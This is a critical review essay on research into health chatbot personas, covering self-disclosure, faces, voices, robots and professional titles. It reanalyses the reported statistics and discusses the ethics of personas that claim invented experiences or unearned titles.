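The case for giving a chatbot a life story rests on reciprocity, the tendency to match what the other party reveals. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) applied this idea to machines. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in Moon's study disclosed more to a computer after it had disclosed something to them, as the social-actors account would predict.

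*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, includes an experiment, first published by Lee and colleagues in 2020, that tested whether the effect lasts. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan talked to a chatbot for seven to ten minutes a day. Every conversation began with questions about the student's mood and day. Every second day the chatbot also asked two sensitive questions, such as whether the student had ever experienced abuse.

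Two of the three groups had small talk with the chatbot before the sensitive questions. In one group the chatbot gave general replies that revealed little about itself, and in the other it described feelings and experiences of its own. The third group had no small talk. The chatbot revealed nothing about itself during the sensitive questions, so any effect had to carry over from the small talk.

Students who had heard the personal stories wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, and those without small talk wrote the shortest. Both small-talk groups expressed more feelings and trusted the chatbot more than the group without small talk. Lee concludes that the chatbot's deep disclosure led students to disclose deeply too, and that the effect lasted throughout the study.

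Only the comparison between the two small-talk groups isolates the effect of the personal story, because the group without small talk had no friendly conversation at all, and some of its members compared the chatbot to a survey. The story led to longer answers to sensitive questions, but it made no significant difference to how much feeling people expressed or how long their answers about their day were. The small talk may account for much of the benefit.

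The difference in length may also be less certain than it looks. Lee says the statistical model allowed for differences between questions, but doesn't say whether it allowed for differences between participants. Each student answered up to 20 sensitive questions, and a talkative student gives many long answers. If the model treated those answers as independent, a few talkative students in a group of 16 could have produced a highly significant result.

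Interviews after the three weeks do fit the reciprocity account. One student said that because the chatbot's answers included details and thoughts, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." Another member of the same group was disappointed that the chatbot gave no advice in return and felt it did not care. A personal story can evidently lead people to expect a kind of response the software can't provide.

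Shan found no such benefit in a second Delft thesis, *Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (2025). In the study, 94 people played a student at risk of expulsion while talking to one of three scripted chatbots. The first revealed nothing. The second added factual remarks, such as that academic stress is common among students. The third claimed to have had similar feelings, saying, for example, "Talking to friends or family helped me more than I expected".

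During the conversation, participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to disclose their fears, feelings, thoughts, habits and relationships. The average was 2.97 with no disclosure from the chatbot, 3.27 with the factual remarks and 3.12 with the emotional ones, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.43). With about 31 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Participants also had trouble telling the styles apart, as only 44% of those who used the factual chatbot correctly identified its style.

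Shan also asked about willingness to share health information before and after the conversation. Willingness rose by 0.32 points after the chatbot that revealed nothing and by 0.20 after the factual one, but fell by 0.29 after the emotional one, a significant difference between the changes (p = 0.013). However, the earlier questions were about chatbots in general and the later ones about "this chatbot", so the drop may mean that the emotional chatbot fell short of what people had expected, not that it made them more guarded overall.

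Several differences could explain why Lee's chatbot did better than Shan's. Lee's students had three weeks to get used to it and wrote real answers, while Shan's participants played a role for a single session. Lee also told students that the chatbot drew on a human counsellor's background and experience, which gave its stories a plausible origin. Shan's emotional chatbot introduced itself as a chatbot and then implied that it had friends and family. People may not confide in return when they know a story is invented, although neither experiment tested this.

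In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) report a result that goes against reciprocity, though not in health care. Fifty people sorted pipe fittings next to an industrial robot arm that made small talk using OpenAI's GPT-4o. With half of them, the robot also brought up fictional past experiences. Those people later reported disclosing less about themselves than the other half did, but the two groups spoke about the same number of words (p = 0.76). The storytelling robot talked more, which may have given people the impression that they had said less.

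### Personas generated to resemble the user

Language models can invent a different life story for every user. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o ask people about a career worry. The system then wrote five characters who had overcome a similar problem, and the user picked one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding work might meet a recent graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. Two comparison groups talked to GPT-4o without a character. In one, the model occasionally made brief, generic remarks about its own feelings or preferences.

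The analysis covered 170 people. GPT-4o also scored the depth of each message from 0 to 3. Messages that scored 2 or more, meaning they shared a concrete personal experience or something more intimate, counted as deep.

| Measure | No persona | Generic remarks | Generated persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant to me" (1–7) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Comfort (1–7) | 5.41 | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Average depth of users' messages (0–3) | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
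| Deep reply after a deep message from the chatbot | No such messages | 42.5% | 62.0% |
| Deep reply after any other message from the chatbot | 37.7% | 45.4% | 24.9% |

People found the generated persona much more relevant and felt a stronger bond with it, but they were not reliably more comfortable. Oh and colleagues also report stronger reciprocity, with users of the generated persona far more likely to reply with something deep when its own message had been deep (62.0% against 24.9%).

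But users did not disclose more deeply overall, and their messages were on average least deep with the generated persona. Both findings can be true because most of the persona's messages were not deep, and people answered those with fewer deep disclosures than people who talked to a chatbot with no persona (24.9% against 37.7%). About a third of the apparent reciprocity comes from this lower baseline. It is also hard to tell whether the persona's stories caused the deeper disclosures, because a persona may tell its story just after the user has raised something personal, and the user may have continued with that subject anyway.

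The persona may not have made people more reserved, since the persona group's messages were already slightly less personal before they met their character (1.39, against 1.54 and 1.59 in the comparison groups). Only the persona group could choose a character, and making that choice may also have increased their sense of relevance and rapport.

In one exchange, the model falsely told a user that it had been promoted. A health persona that claims to have recovered from depression might be more persuasive, but that claim would also be false. Oh and colleagues warn that feigned experience in mental health or medical advice could create undue trust and discourage people from seeking professional help. They add that the risk was lower in their experiment, which covered only career worries.

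### A stranger or a companion

A persona also implies a relationship with the user. Cox and colleagues tested two opposite versions, neither dependent on a human name. One chatbot called itself a "friendly stranger" who would not remember the conversation, and the other a "friendly companion" who would remember it and get to know the user. In two short sessions a day apart, 127 people answered four questions about loneliness and relationships and four about hobbies and tastes, in random order. The questions were fixed, and GPT-4o wrote only the acknowledgements.

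People who had to talk about loneliness in the first session were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (5.9 against 5.2 out of 7). When hobbies came first, this difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion. Some companion users said the easy topics had helped them open up, while others who began with loneliness found it intrusive.

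Greater comfort did not clearly lead people to disclose more. Answers to the stranger were longer on average (84 words against 71), but the difference was not statistically significant. People also did not rate themselves as more honest with it, although almost everyone rated their honesty near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference.

The stranger also promised to forget, so privacy may explain its advantage just as well as the relationship does. The promise was not strictly true, since the researchers logged the messages in both versions to count words and fix technical faults. A clinic could not easily make the same promise, because it often has to keep a record of what patients report. The companion's advantage would also be hard to reproduce in a service that people use once, because someone asking about alcohol and antidepressants probably does not want to talk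 about books first.

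## Does a face or a voice change disclosure and trust?

Once a deployer has chosen Anna's name and tone, they must decide whether users will see a face or hear a voice. The options range from a photograph beside the text to an animated speaking character or a robot in a waiting room. Researchers have tested how such features affect what people disclose, how comfortable they say they are about sharing, and how far they trust the character or its advice. A feature may improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

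### Pictures

Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, varied only a text chatbot's picture and recorded what people wrote to it. They recruited 178 adults through social networks, mainly in German-speaking countries and northern Italy. Each person saw the chatbot as a slightly stylised photograph of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle, and could skip any of its questions. The researchers counted the words in the answers to four open questions and scored the depth of those answers, using signs such as concrete details, embarrassing information and admissions of failure.

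When the chatbot asked what they were most afraid of, people who saw the photograph wrote more than those who saw the robot drawing or the circle. Their answers were also deeper, by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with the robot drawing and 0.4 compared with the circle. The researchers had expected people to disclose less to the photograph.

Answers to the other three open questions showed no such difference. Those questions asked what people liked doing with those closest to them, why they loved a particular person and what they most disliked about their own looks. If a woman's face made people more open in general, they should also have disclosed more about their looks.

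The result for fears could also be partly due to chance. It takes 16 tests to compare the photograph with each alternative on two measures and four questions, and about one in 20 tests will be significant when there is no real effect. All four significant results came from the same question and the same 60 people, so a few people in that group who had a lot to say about their fears could have produced them all. Only the difference in depth between the photograph and the robot drawing (p = 0.002) would still be significant after a standard correction for 16 tests.

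Later accounts describe the finding in more general terms. Schlögl (2023), in a summary with the same title, writes that people disclosed more to the humanlike chatbot, particularly about fears. Schlögl also notes that people answered in private, which may have made them more open, and that a still picture may have avoided the eeriness of an almost human moving face.

*Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) has the opposite weakness. It separated the chatbot's appearance from its conversational style, but measured only willingness to disclose. The study analysed answers from 248 people on a Chinese survey platform, who watched a chatbot advise someone with insomnia to try mindfulness meditation and imagined that they were the user. The chatbot appeared as either a humanlike cartoon or a robot, and spoke either in a friendly way ("What can I do for you?")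 or mechanically ("Please enter a question").

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to share information such as their taste in music, their health and the length of their longest relationship. Appearance made no significant difference overall (p = 0.66). Average willingness differed by about 0.07 points between the two appearances, and the published figures make a true difference of more than about 0.4 points unlikely. Style had a much larger effect. Willingness averaged 5.22 for the friendly chatbot and 4.26 for the mechanical one.

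Some of that gap may come from how helpful the chatbot seemed. The friendly version promised targeted advice and warned that the exercise could be boring, while the mechanical one credited its instructions to Baidu Encyclopedia. People also rated the same cartoon as more humanlike when it came with friendly text than with mechanical text (4.72 versus 3.98).

Chen and colleagues recommend matching the picture to the style of the text, because the two interacted (p = 0.032). With friendly text, willingness was higher for the cartoon than for the robot (5.36 vs. 5.08), but with mechanical text it was lower (4.05 vs. 4.47). A human face may lead people to expect friendliness that text such as "Please enter a question" lacks. However, neither difference between pictures was significant on its own (p = 0.23 and 0.065), so the case for matching is weak. Matching also matters less now, because current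 language models rarely sound mechanical unless a deployer instructs them to.

### Does a face make people want to look good?

A face might increase disclosure while making it less honest. In the experiment by Stock and colleagues, people who saw the photograph reported offering their seat to a stranger more often than people who saw the circle. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, so the two groups should have been about equally considerate on average. The photograph may therefore have prompted more flattering answers.

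The evidence is weak, however. The reported test statistics imply that the comparison included only about 65 of the 112 people in the two groups, perhaps because people could answer "I don't know". The researchers also asked how often people gave money to a homeless person, which is just as flattering to claim, and reported no difference.

Earlier studies of faces had mixed results. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, Pickard and Roster (2020) found that people disclosed more to a faceless agent than to a human or to an agent with a humanlike face, with no significant difference between those two. This is the most direct evidence that a face can make people feel some of the reserve they feel with a human interviewer. The review also describes a health website where humanlike images made people more conscious of how they appeared to others, which reduced disclosure (Sah and Peng,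 2015). But in an experiment with psychotherapy chatbots, a more humanlike profile picture made people like the chatbot more without significantly changing what they disclosed (Lee and Lee, 2023).

An older experiment by Pickard and colleagues (2016) compared animated interviewers with human ones. People found it easier to tell negative and sensitive things to the animated interviewer and positive things to the human. This shows that people can prefer an artificial face to a real person. But all of the animated interviewers had a visible form, so the experiment did not test whether people would have disclosed more with no face at all.

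### Animated characters

A moving, speaking character has many more humanlike cues than a photograph. *Computer's human-likeness and its effects on willingness to disclose health-relevant information* (2022), an entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), describes a University of Auckland trial that compared three ways of asking the same health questions. Adults aged 18 to 35 filled in an online questionnaire, typed to a chatbot with a still humanlike picture, or talked to a "digital human", an animated young woman who spoke, kept eye contact and moved her head and shoulders. The 24 questions covered exercise, alcohol, drugs, sexual risk, drunk driving, loneliness and recent emotional events.

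The trial measured how socially desirable the answers were, how many questions people refused, and how many words they used. Social desirability comes closer to measuring honesty than word count does. With random assignment, the groups should be about equally lonely on average, so if one group reports less loneliness, the way of asking has probably influenced the answers. This comparison cannot show which individuals answered inaccurately.

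Participants gave the most socially desirable answers about loneliness to the digital human, fewer to the chatbot and the fewest on the questionnaire, according to MedPath's entry of the same title. This order would fit with people trying harder to impress a more humanlike interviewer. It also fits Vardoulakis's dissertation, in which social desirability bias grew over time with an animated character but not with text. However, only three of the trial's 18 closed questions were about loneliness, so the result may not extend to drinking or drug use.

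The face may not be responsible either. Under the ANZCTR protocol, researchers told people in the digital-human group that the system continuously collected speech and video so that it could hear them and make eye contact. Knowing a camera is on could make anyone more guarded, even without a face on the screen. These participants also had to answer aloud, while the other groups typed or clicked. To isolate the effect of the face, the researchers would have needed a version with the same voice, microphone and camera but no visible character.

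The registry entry also cites an experiment in which Schuetzler and colleagues (2018) varied whether a chatbot had a body and whether it responded to what people said. People gave more socially desirable answers about how often they had recently been drunk when the chatbot was responsive and had no body. Being in a conversation may therefore be enough to make people want to look good, even without a face. If so, removing Anna's photograph would not necessarily make answers about alcohol more honest, because Anna would still respond to what the patient said.

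The SimSensei experiment does not settle the matter, because it varied what people believed about the character and not its face.

Two further studies used ratings to examine how the details of a character's appearance matter. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels*, Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues (2025) had 47 people fill in a health questionnaire while six animated characters took turns reading the questions aloud. The characters were a male and a female doctor, a man and a woman in casual clothes, a woman in goth style, and a beaver. Participants rated each character on qualities such as warmth and competence, and rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with it.

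Among the four conventional human characters, clothing affected ratings of competence and attractiveness but had no significant effect on comfort with sharing. Of those who chose a favourite, 28 picked a doctor, two picked the beaver and nobody picked the goth. The doctors also had the title "Dr.", so the clothes alone may not explain their popularity.

Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that seeming human had minimal impact on the disclosure of health data. Their experiment can't show this, because they compared ratings, not the health answers people gave to each character. They also note that people rated their favourite character lower for being humanlike (3.23 out of 5) than for competence (4.02). But a low average does not show that seeming human had little influence on the choice, because people could have preferred the least artificial character even if most of them seemed rather artificial.

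In *Size Matters*, Ashrafi, Vona and colleagues (2025) projected the same female character onto a wall at five sizes, from 70 to about 175 centimetres tall. All 23 participants answered health questions from every version. Size significantly affected how attractive and easy to understand they found the character, but the researchers reported no significant effect on trust or social presence. One of the trust scores combined two separate outcomes, willingness to share sensitive data and belief that the character would keep the data secure.

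The study had 23 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on trust. The article also reports size preferences inconsistently. In the results, men gave their highest ratings to the life-sized character and women to the slightly smaller one, but according to the conclusion, women tended to prefer the life-sized version. The study is therefore a poor basis for choosing a character's size.

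### Robots and smart speakers

A physical robot might matter more than anything on a screen because it shares the room with the person talking to it. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, tested this in three laboratory experiments at the University of Glasgow. Every participant spoke with a human experimenter, a Google smart speaker and a small humanlike robot called NAO. The smart speaker had only a voice, while the robot also looked towards the participant and gestured as it spoke. In the last experiment, the robot also nodded while listening.

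The topics ranged from student finances in the first experiment to relationships and physical and mental health in the last. Participants believed the robot and the speaker ran by themselves, but the experimenter was choosing their prewritten lines. The researchers counted the words people said and asked them to rate how much they had disclosed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Experiment | Robot | Speaker | Human |
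|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 1 (26 people) | 97 | 90 | 132 |
| Average words | 2 (27 people) | 46 | 47 | 89 |
| Average words | 3 (61 people) | 86 | 85 | 127 |
| Self-rated disclosure | 1 | 3.30 | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Self-rated disclosure | 2 | 3.87 | 2.97 | 4.12 |
| Self-rated disclosure | 3 | 3.26 | 2.98 | 3.63 |

People said almost the same number of words to the robot and the speaker in every experiment, even though they spoke to the robot in a higher-pitched voice and consistently rated it as more able to sense and feel. The estimates don't rule out a moderate difference. In the largest experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from about 24 words more with the robot to about 22 words more with the speaker.

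Self-ratings differed somewhat from these results. On average, people thought they had disclosed more to the robot than to the speaker in all three experiments, although the difference was significant only in the second. A robot may therefore make a conversation feel more revealing without getting people to say more, though word counts don't measure the depth of what people disclose. A clinic that judged such a robot by a satisfaction survey could easily overestimate how much it was learning from patients.

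In the second and third experiments, participants used significantly more words with the human experimenter than with either machine. The experimenter followed the same script and stayed silent while participants answered, so follow-up questions cannot explain the difference. This fits the earlier finding that people often write more when they think they are writing to a person.

### Voice

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a voice. The robot and the smart speaker that Laban and colleagues compared both spoke. Unlike the chatbot, the digital human in the Auckland trial had a voice, but it also had a moving face and a camera, and people answered it aloud. Chen and colleagues used only text and suggested voice as a subject for future research. From these studies, a deployer can predict almost nothing about what would happen if Anna read the same messages aloud.

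A voice, like a name, could build rapport or bring back the fear of being judged. If people also have to reply aloud, they may hold back about things like how much they drink because someone nearby could overhear.

A good experiment would keep the chatbot's words the same and independently vary whether the chatbot speaks or writes and whether the user speaks or writes. Otherwise, users' reluctance to speak aloud could be mistaken for a reaction to the chatbot's voice.

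Disclosure is also hard to compare between speech and text, because a spoken answer can contain more words than a typed one without revealing more. In the third Glasgow experiment, people talked to the robot at roughly 130 words a minute, much faster than most people type. The Auckland trial counted words for both typed and spoken answers, so a longer average answer to the digital human would not by itself show greater openness. Coding the personal facts in each transcript would avoid this problem.

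### Trust in the character and its advice

Most of the evidence on trust comes from videos that people watched and rated. Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism, Social Presence*, studied chatbots that ask about symptoms and direct patients to a suitable doctor. They showed six short videos to each of 103 experienced users of online medical services in China. In each video, the chatbot had an animated cartoon face that smiled and winked, a still portrait or no picture. It either introduced itself as Xiaoling and used greetings and thanks, or called itself "service assistant" and used commands such as "start" and "quit".

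The animated face raised social presence from 4.72 to 5.19 out of 7 compared with no picture. The still portrait (4.83) was not significantly better than no picture, which suggests that a photograph of Anna might add little. Humanlike wording raised social presence by a full point, from 4.41 to 5.41, so wording again mattered more than appearance. (The article also prints a table with much lower averages for social presence, but the conditions come in the same order.)

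People who reported more social presence reported more trust and fewer privacy concerns. Finding the chatbot likable, sociable and friendly predicted trust even better than social presence did. Those who trusted the chatbot more were more willing to give it personal information.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that humanlike cues can help build trust. But they tested whether the cues changed social presence and whether social presence correlated with trust, not whether the cues changed trust. They could easily have tested this, because every participant rated trust after every video. Without this comparison, the correlation might arise because people who generally like medical chatbots give high ratings for warmth, trust and willingness to share, whatever the chatbot looks like.

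In Huo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the more humanlike of the two sleep-advice videos felt more social presence. The researchers used a mediation analysis to test whether this led to trust. In their model, social presence makes the presenter seem more credible, which makes people trust the information.

A mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into parts. The total effect is the ordinary difference in trust between the two groups. The indirect effect is the part that appears to pass through the intermediate steps, and the direct effect is whatever remains:

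total effect = direct effect + indirect effects

Huo and colleagues estimated the video's indirect effect on trust, through social presence and then credibility, at 0.203 (95% confidence interval 0.143 to 0.273). They calculated it by multiplying the effect of the video on social presence, the association between social presence and credibility, and the association between credibility and trust. The direct effect was −0.041 and not significant (−0.196 to 0.114).

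People who saw the more humanlike video probably trusted the information somewhat more, even though the analysis found no further effect on trust after accounting for social presence and credibility. If the two estimates are on the same scale, they add up to about 0.16. The model also allows the video to affect trust through social presence alone or credibility alone, and the published estimates suggest that both of these shorter routes were positive. The published hypothesis tests do not include the simple comparison of average trust that would settle whether trust was higher.

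It is harder to know why trust rose, if it did. Because people were randomly assigned to groups, the difference in social presence between the groups was caused by the whole package. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much social presence people felt or how credible they found the presenter. They measured both, along with trust, in one questionnaire straight after the video.

Suppose some viewers are enthusiastic about AI and others distrust it. The enthusiasts rate the presenter as warm and credible and the information as reliable, while the sceptics rate all three low. Social presence and trust will then be correlated within each experimental group even if neither affects the other. Multiplying that correlation by the video's real effect on social presence produces a positive indirect effect. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this problem.

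The order of events could also differ from the model. A viewer who already knows that the sleep advice is sensible may find the presenter credible for that reason, and then warm to them. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the order from their measurements, or rule out other influences, including attitudes to AI and health literacy. Collecting the three ratings at different times would help establish the order but would not remove the influence of prior attitudes. A stronger test would vary the presenter's credibility independently of the humanlike cues, for example by adding verifiable medical references to half of the videos in each group.

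Even a confirmed increase in trust would not show that the trust was appropriate. Both videos gave the same recommendations, so the experiment could not test whether the more humanlike presenter would also have made viewers more likely to believe bad advice.

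## Does calling the persona a doctor, a nurse or a fellow patient change trust?

Calling a chatbot "Anna, your nurse" makes a false claim, which the name Anna alone does not. Nurses have trained, passed examinations and registered with a regulator, and they can lose the right to practise. None of this is true of a chatbot, so the title suggests a competence that nobody has certified. Some lawmakers have begun to restrict titles that imply a medical licence. "Anna, who has been through depression too" is also false, but the claim is about experience rather than qualifications.

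A role might make a chatbot more credible in several ways. While planning a chatbot about breast cancer screening, Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming*, drew on a marketing framework in which people judge a source by its expertise, its trustworthiness and its similarity to them. Calling the persona a doctor signals expertise, while calling it a fellow patient signals similarity, since someone who has faced the same decision may understand it better. A hospital's logo signals that an institution is accountable for the advice. One persona can combine these signals, such as a doctor from the patient's own community.

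### Ebony the doctor and Ebony the survivor

In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) tested two roles for a chatbot meant to text Black women in the United States and schedule mammograms. Black women there are more likely than white women to be diagnosed late with breast cancer and more likely to die of it. The team designed the chatbot with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for breast cancer survivors in Washington State. The organisation's founder chose a picture of a Black woman for the persona, and a participant in an earlier focus group suggested the name Ebony.

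The researchers analysed answers from 494 Black women aged 40 to 74, out of 550 who responded. Each woman saw one of five versions of a scripted chatbot. In four versions, the chatbot was called Ebony. She was either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and she spoke either directly (using commands and words such as "now") or politely ("would you like to…?"). The control version had no name, picture or first-person language, and presented only facts about breast cancer and racial inequality. Participants watched animated images of the opening messages and could not reply. They then rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they would be to schedule a mammogram with it.

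| Version | People | Trust (1–5) | Intention to use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 111 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 96 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 94 | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 89 | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 104 | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The polite doctor scored highest on both measures. She scored 0.20 points higher than the control for trust (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38) and 0.34 points higher for intention (0.02 to 0.65). Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for comparing four personas with the control. Overall, the five versions did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.29) or intention (p = 0.07).

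The two doctor versions together earned significantly more trust than the control (p = 0.04), while the two survivor versions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), but the choice between doctor and survivor made almost no difference to trust. The doctor versions averaged 3.71 and the survivor versions 3.68, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.11 points in the survivor's favour to 0.17 in the doctor's. If Ebony did earn more trust than the control, the reason could be anything the doctor and survivor versions shared, such as the face, the name, the first-person language or the fact that she was a Black woman.

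The role may have mattered more for intention. From the published averages, the doctor scored 3.72 and the survivor 3.48, a gap of 0.24 with a rough interval of 0.01 to 0.47. Langevin and colleagues did not report this comparison, and it is only one of many that the data allow. If the gap is real, women may have seen a doctor as better suited to discussing appointments without trusting her any more. Some who saw the survivor suggested that a conversation about booking an appointment would feel more natural with a health professional or an administrator.

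Intention was slightly higher with the polite style than with the direct one (3.70 against 3.49, p = 0.05). The researchers had expected the opposite, because older Black adults in an earlier interview study had found directness more factual and less biased. The reason is unclear, since participants didn't rate the polite versions as significantly more polite or the direct ones as significantly more direct. The polite wording may have come across as warm. In their comments, 15 of 91 women who saw the polite doctor called the chatbot warm, caring or friendly, compared with 8 of 89 who saw the direct doctor.

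The team also modelled which ratings were associated with a stronger intention to use the chatbot. Trust was a strong predictor and perceived expertise was not, which surprised them given the polite doctor's high scores. But the best model included both ratings, and the trust scale had items about competence. If people are more willing to use a chatbot that seems expert because they trust it more, most of that effect will not show up in a model that holds trust constant.

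These results reflect participants' first impressions of a chatbot they had not used. The researchers did not measure whether anyone booked a mammogram or went for screening. They also recruited through online survey panels, which may have missed many of the women who have the most trouble getting screened.

### Recognition and stereotyping

The women who saw Ebony had mixed reactions to her identity. Many liked being represented, and one wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." Others thought the persona was a stereotype, and one pointed out that not all women of colour have natural hair and big hoop earrings. A woman who saw the control version asked for an African American avatar because she found words alone less engaging.

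Eleven women who saw the doctor and five who saw the survivor also complained about the name, calling it stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive (about 6% and 3% of those who commented). One thought the doctor would have been just as effective if named "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan". Langevin and colleagues suggest that the name may have reduced trust in the doctor versions more than in the survivor versions. This is possible, but too few women complained to be sure.

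A persona that pleases some people and offends others may get the same average rating as one that leaves everybody indifferent. Trust varied more in all four Ebony versions (standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.76) than in the control (0.59), which may reflect such a split. Members of the community had chosen both the picture and the name, but the complaints show that a few people in a design meeting can't speak for everyone who will see the result.

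The experiment can't show whether sharing an ethnic background with the persona raised trust, because every version of Ebony was Black and the control had no identity. To find out, researchers would have to vary the doctor's apparent background separately from her title. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022) used a similar design in *Effects of personalization and source expertise on users' health beliefs*. Their online experiment in China independently varied whether a health chatbot's answers were personalised and whether they carried a sign of expertise.

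Several women objected to the survivor because a chatbot cannot have had cancer. One wrote, "She is just a chatbot," and suggested that Ebony should be a real survivor who uses the chatbot to pass on her message. Another said that the chatbot seemed a little untrustworthy when it claimed that screening had saved its life. Langevin and colleagues report that complaints of inauthenticity were more common about the survivor than about the doctor, although the doctor chatbot had no medical degree. People may read "doctor" as a description of what the chatbot does and "survivor" as a claim about its past. If so, they are less likely to challenge "doctor", the title that implies medical competence.

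A chatbot could share a real, named patient's story to offer users someone similar to them without falsely claiming to be a patient itself. Some indirect evidence suggests that peers are persuasive in this setting. In *The Impact of Chatbot Type and Normative Messaging on Chatbot Usage Intention* (2026), 1,000 US adults considered a chatbot that offered information on cancer prevention and genetic risk. Messages that appealed to the norms of peers or family led to a stronger intention to use it than messages that appealed to experts. The study compared ways of promoting a chatbot, so the chatbot did not need to pose as a peer.

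### Doctor, nurse or nursing student

The two Ebonys differed in their life stories as well as their titles. Biro, Linder and Neyens came closer to changing only the persona's title in *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona* (2023). At Clemson University in South Carolina, 71 students aged 18 to 26 spent up to 15 minutes asking a chatbot about blood pressure. It introduced itself as "Dr Sarah", "Nurse Sarah" or "Nursing Student Sarah" and repeated that label with every reply. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the replies from a prepared list, which had a technical version and a plain one.

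The chatbot's title had no detectable effect on trust, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding one. Biro and colleagues measured trust with a single statement, "I trust the chatbot", and divided people into those who agreed and those who didn't. Only nine of the 71 people did not agree, which left little room for any title to raise trust and made the estimates imprecise. The odds of trusting Dr Sarah could have been anywhere from a seventh to five times the odds of trusting Nurse Sarah.

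Students found the chatbot harder to use when it was presented as a nursing student than as a nurse (p = 0.02), although it worked the same way. The gap was roughly 0.4 points, and the average rating was 6.0. People may be less forgiving of a system's faults when it has a junior title. However, the doctor also scored somewhat lower than the nurse, so ratings did not simply rise with qualification.

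The chatbot's title also did not significantly affect what students learned, as measured by a test before and after the conversation. The wording of its replies did affect learning, and students who received the technical version had 2.7 times the odds of being in the half that improved most, compared with those who received the plain version. These were university students, and people with lower health literacy (the ability to understand and use health information) might well learn more from the plain version. Within this fairly uniform group, students with higher health literacy were more likely to trust the chatbot, whatever its title.

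The transcripts may explain why the title had so little effect. Only four students greeted Sarah or addressed her personally, one of them with "Hello Nursing Student Sarah, what a strange name." Some typed phrases such as "symptoms of high blood pressure", as they would into a search engine. A title probably matters less when people use the chatbot to look something up. It could still matter in a longer conversation about the user's own health, but a 15-minute exercise on an assigned topic can't test that.

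### Distant experts and close companions

Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, compared a wider range of roles. They built a text chatbot for a programme to help people change aspects of their personality, and gave it one of four identities:

- "PersonalityCoach" represented a university institute and had the university's logo as its picture.
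- "Dr. Change" represented an experienced psychotherapist.
- "Milo" or "Mila" represented someone who had once taken part in the same programme.
- "MySelfCoach" simulated the user's own inner voice, and users could upload a photograph of themselves.

The researchers arranged these roles from distant to close and changed much more than the title to fit, so each role combined several cues. The institution and the doctor used the formal German word for "you", while the peer and the inner voice used the informal one, along with emojis, jokes and small talk. The institution's script was also much shorter, with 51 messages compared with 73 to 77 in the others.

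In 2017, researchers randomly assigned 202 adults in Germany to versions of the chatbot with different roles. Participants spent about 16 minutes on a conversation that simulated three days of the programme, then rated how close they felt to the chatbot, whether they would use it, and their emotional bond with it, which includes liking and trust. The chatbot's role made no significant difference overall (p = 0.88).

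Age seemed to affect which role people preferred. Participants under 40 rated the institution and the doctor higher than older participants did, but rated the peer and the inner voice lower. The difference was clearest for the inner voice, where older participants rated their bond 1.2 points higher. Nißen and colleagues suggest that younger people wanted guidance from an authority, while older people had more life experience and trusted their own judgement more.

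These results do not establish that older patients should get a peer, because they mostly compare age groups within a role, whereas a deployer has to choose between roles for a given patient. The only significant difference between roles within an age group was that younger people felt less of a bond with the inner voice than with the institution. Among people aged 40 or over, no role did significantly better than any other. The age groups also came from splitting the sample near its median, so 40 may not mark a real change in preferences. The study cannot show whether preferences change as people age or stay with a generation, so it is unclear which group's results apply now to someone who was 35 in 2017 and is about 44 today.

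Another 49 people read descriptions of all four roles and chose one. Twenty-nine chose the peer, eight the institution, eight the doctor and four the inner voice. People who chose the peer reported a stronger bond with it than people who were assigned it (5.28 against 4.54).

Nißen and colleagues see this as a benefit of free choice, but it may just show that people who like the idea of a peer also like talking to one. The group assigned the peer included people who would have picked another role, so its average would be lower even if choosing itself had no effect. A fairer test would first ask everyone which role they preferred, then compare people who were allowed to choose that role with people who were assigned it at random.

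### An institution's name

The experiment with the four roles provides little evidence about the effect of institutional backing, even though one of the roles was an institution. Every participant read that researchers and psychotherapists from the University of Zurich had developed the chatbot, so Dr. Change and Mila had the same university's backing as PersonalityCoach. A proper test would withhold the university's name from half of the users.

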